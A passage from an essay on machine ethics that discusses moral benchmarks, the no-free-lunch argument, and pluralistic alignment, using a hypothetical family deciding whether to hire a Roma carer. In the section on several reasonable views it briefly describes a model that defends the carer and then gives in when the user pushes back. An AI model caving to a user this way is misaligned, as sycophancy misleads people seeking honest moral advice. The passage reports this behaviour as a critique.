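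They would prefer AI to be more like a seat belt, which protects people without understanding ethics. This is a good model for a lot of software but is harder to apply to a chatbot, because people will ask it about the frail parent, and any reply, including a refusal, may affect what they do.

Different wording would answer part of the objection. If Delphi had said "most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong", users would have known whose opinion it was and could have disagreed with it. They still couldn't have asked those Americans for their reasons.

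### Moral benchmarks

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark that measures whether an AI system is ethical. They focus on tests made from dilemmas, such as the Moral Machine's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Suppose a company trains a car on the Moral Machine's data, tests it on more of the same data, and advertises it as more ethical than a competitor's. The score measures only how closely the car's choices match those of visitors to the Moral Machine website.

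They say that dilemmas have no right answer by design, because philosophers invented them to bring out conflicts between theories. That goes too far, since many philosophers who write about the trolley problem argue for a particular answer. But they don't agree on one, so it is a poor test question. The objection applies less to ETHICS, which excludes cases that raters disagreed about.

LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that any benchmark for ethics assumes moral realism, because answers can only be marked against moral facts. However, a relativist could mark answers against the standards of a named society. LaCroix and Luccioni would call this measuring conformity to convention, but a relativist thinks there are no moral standards beyond those of a society. LaCroix and Luccioni are right that researchers seldom say which view they rely on.

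Their last argument would hold even if everyone accepted realism. A system that acts in the world will meet rare situations that no test includes, and a mistake in one of them may do serious harm. Driving tests and medical exams have the same limitation and are still worth having. But because of it, a moral benchmark is better at exposing bad systems than at certifying good ones. It can catch a model that approves of torturing someone for fun, which is a failure on almost any theory. A model that passes every item may still give terrible advice in a situation the benchmark leaves out.

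LaCroix and Luccioni suggest that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because values always belong to somebody. By that standard, if a model predicts what a community expects, researchers should report its score as accuracy in predicting those expectations, not as a measure of right and wrong.

### The no-free-lunch argument

Rivelli makes a broader claim, that no machine could discover an ethics from data alone. He gives three obstacles and considers each of them sufficient:

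- **The is–ought gap:** descriptive data can't justify a moral principle.
- **The no-free-lunch theorems:** David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A learner succeeds only if its built-in assumptions suit the problem, and people choose those assumptions.
- **The ought–is gap:** applying an abstract principle to a real situation means listening to the people involved, who have moral claims of their own.

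A small example shows how the no-free-lunch idea applies to learning. Suppose a model has to predict whether each of three new cases will be judged right or wrong. There are eight possible sets of verdicts. If all eight are equally likely, any prediction will get 1.5 verdicts correct on average, however many other cases the model has studied. Learning works only because similar cases tend to get similar verdicts, which makes some of the eight sets more likely than others.

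But this is just as true of recognising cats, which machines learn to do from photographs. The assumption that similar things get similar labels helps with both tasks and is hardly an ethical commitment. Rivelli's own example is a hospital program that classifies patients as high-risk only when their estimated risk is at least 80%. This threshold saves money but misses some early cases, so setting it is certainly an ethical choice. But the choice is about which errors are worse, and a hospital would have to make it even if the no-free-lunch theorems were false.

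The is–ought gap, too, proves less than it seems to. Children also learn morality from facts about what people around them say and do, and many grow up to be good judges of right and wrong. Hume's point is about how to justify a moral claim, not how someone comes to hold it. Rivelli admits that the ought–is gap is the weakest of the three. A model should ask what the father and the sister want, but their answers are more data.

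It does follow that people make value-laden choices whenever they build such a system, if only by deciding what data to use. Rivelli counts even this as confirming his principle, so it is difficult to imagine a system that would refute it. He also concludes that ethical AI needs continuing human oversight and that people keep the ultimate ethical authority. This may well be good policy, but it is a claim about what ought to happen, and by his own first argument, facts about machine learning alone can't establish it.

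The proposal is compatible with the modest conclusion, because a developer chooses the dataset and a user chooses the culture. But under this design, the model follows local norms whether or not either of them has decided that those norms are the right ones to follow.

### What it means to generalise well

Saying that a model's moral judgement "generalises well" usually means that the model predicts new answers like those it was trained on. Researchers can test this directly on cases held out from training, because the correct answers already exist.

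Predicting judgements about unfamiliar situations is harder. Suppose the child wants an AI copy of their voice to phone the father every evening. Few datasets contain anything similar, but researchers can still test the model's prediction directly by describing the idea to people and recording their reactions.

A model could also generalise by giving the answers people would reach after reflection, even where these differ from anything they have said. Such answers are closer to what someone asking for moral advice wants, but no dataset of ordinary judgements contains them. The usual way of scoring a model penalises it for giving these answers when they differ from the recorded judgements.

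Say the child decides to take the job and looks for a carer. The best applicant is Roma. Suppose that 70% of people in the region think the family should turn her down for that reason, and that only 20% would think so after getting to know some Roma carers and considering the matter properly. If *q* is the share of people who say "turn her down" and *p* is the probability that a model gives to this answer, the model's average loss (its penalty for wrong predictions) is

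loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A model that predicts 70% has a loss of 0.61, while one that predicts 20%, the answer people would give after reflection, has a loss of 1.19 on the same data. Training would therefore push the model away from the reflective answer and towards the prejudice.

Researchers can test for reflective judgement indirectly. They could give a group of people time, evidence and the chance to hear from those affected, then check whether a model trained on the group's first answers predicts their later ones. They could also have the model look for cases where two possible principles lead to different answers and ask people about those cases. Both methods would help, but somebody has to choose the evidence and decide when people have reflected enough, and those choices could change the result.

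### When the majority endorses harm

The carer's case is invented, but the problem is common. Kazeev and Phan cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide, including a majority in some countries, think children need physical punishment to be brought up properly, and that 67 countries still criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex. A model that faithfully followed local opinion would have to accommodate such views wherever they prevail.

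Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can reflect people's different values:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from whichever perspective someone specifies, such as a culture or a philosophy.
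- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

The proposal is a form of steerable pluralism. The table compares it with the other two and with a universal minimum, which forbids certain harms whatever the culture:

| Response | Should the family turn the carer down? | Should the child take the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the local norm (steerable) | Yes | No |
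| Apply a universal minimum | Not because she is Roma | The minimum doesn't settle it |
| Present several reasonable views (Overton) | Depends on which views count as reasonable | Gives the case for staying, going and paying for care |
| Match the spread of opinion (distributional) | "Yes" in 70% of replies | "No" as often as local people would say it |

#### Following the local norm

There is some reason to tell the child what the neighbours think, since the family needs to know that the carer may face hostility and that the father's friends may stop visiting. But recommending that the family turn the carer down goes further than warning them, because she would suffer for a norm that she never agreed to. She lives in the region too, and the people closest to her probably have quite different norms, so a prompt that names "the local culture" already favours the majority.

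Sorensen and colleagues accept that someone has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and they suggest that developers may want to exclude some, such as hate speech. So even steerable pluralism needs a limit that doesn't come from the culture.

#### A universal minimum

Human rights are the obvious choice for that limit. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids discrimination and gives everyone the right to work, so the model would tell the family to judge the carer on her ability but would still warn them about the neighbours.

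The usual objection is that the minimum itself comes from one culture. No country voted against the Declaration in 1948, but eight abstained, and much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. A better defence is that people tend to accept norms like the one against Roma carers only as long as those norms aren't applied to them. This is also a moral argument, which its supporters have to make openly.

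Kazeev and Phan try to avoid the charge of cultural bias by proposing a different minimum. Their model would aim to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful. They concede that this choice belongs to a tradition, but say that each standard can be checked against something other than popular opinion, such as reality for accuracy and results for competence.

This minimum is probably too weak for the hard cases. Where the law allows employers to reject Roma applicants, a family hiring a carer can do so lawfully and honestly. Competence might not prevent it either, because Kazeev and Phan measure competence against the user's own goal, which might be to keep the neighbours happy. They say that values such as gender roles have no outside benchmark, and that AI should adapt to local values when no benchmark favours either side and the minimum stays intact. By that test, AI could adapt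 to a good deal of prejudice, which they clearly don't want. Protecting the carer requires a principle about how to treat people, which rights provide.

#### Several reasonable views

Overton pluralism suits the job abroad very well, since thoughtful people disagree about it and the child would benefit from hearing why. With the carer, everything depends on the word "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues define the window for a question *x* as the set of all reasonable answers:

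W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Turning the carer down has 70% support, so it qualifies. The definition allows developers to add restrictions, such as safety rules, but without one the model would present discrimination as one sensible option among several. Sorensen and colleagues warn about this kind of false balance.

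Including a wider range of views doesn't guarantee that each user sees them, either. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model's answers may cover many views across all its users, while each user sees only answers that agree with them. For example, a model might defend the carer at first and then give in when the child pushes back.

#### Matching the spread of opinion

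A distributionally pluralistic model satisfies

P(model answers y | x) = P(a member of the population answers y | x)

A model that gives each answer as often as people do suits a researcher simulating a survey. But when families ask it for advice, the answer they get depends largely on chance. Seven in ten would be told to reject the carer, three would be told the opposite, and none would learn that opinion is divided. Reporting the split would tell them this without recommending either choice.

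*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that a model that copies the spread of opinion in a society may amplify that society's biases when people use it for moral guidance. The result also depends on the population chosen, since support for turning the carer down might be close to zero among Roma residents. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should always state whose judgements define success, whether those of everyone, a country or a smaller group. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality often shapes survey results. If employers have kept Roma out of care work for decades, few local people will have met a Roma carer, which will affect their answers.

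#### Combining the responses

A model could combine these responses by refusing to recommend discrimination, presenting the reasonable views that remain, and reporting what local people think as a fact about the situation. The universal minimum has to come first because the other two don't protect the carer without it.

The minimum settles almost nothing about the original question. The Universal Declaration gives the child a right to leave the country and the father a right to security in old age, and both rights can be respected if someone reliable looks after him. Within those limits, local expectations deserve a lot of weight. Even Kazeev and Phan, who want AI to resist many popular values, call advice incompetent if it ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age.
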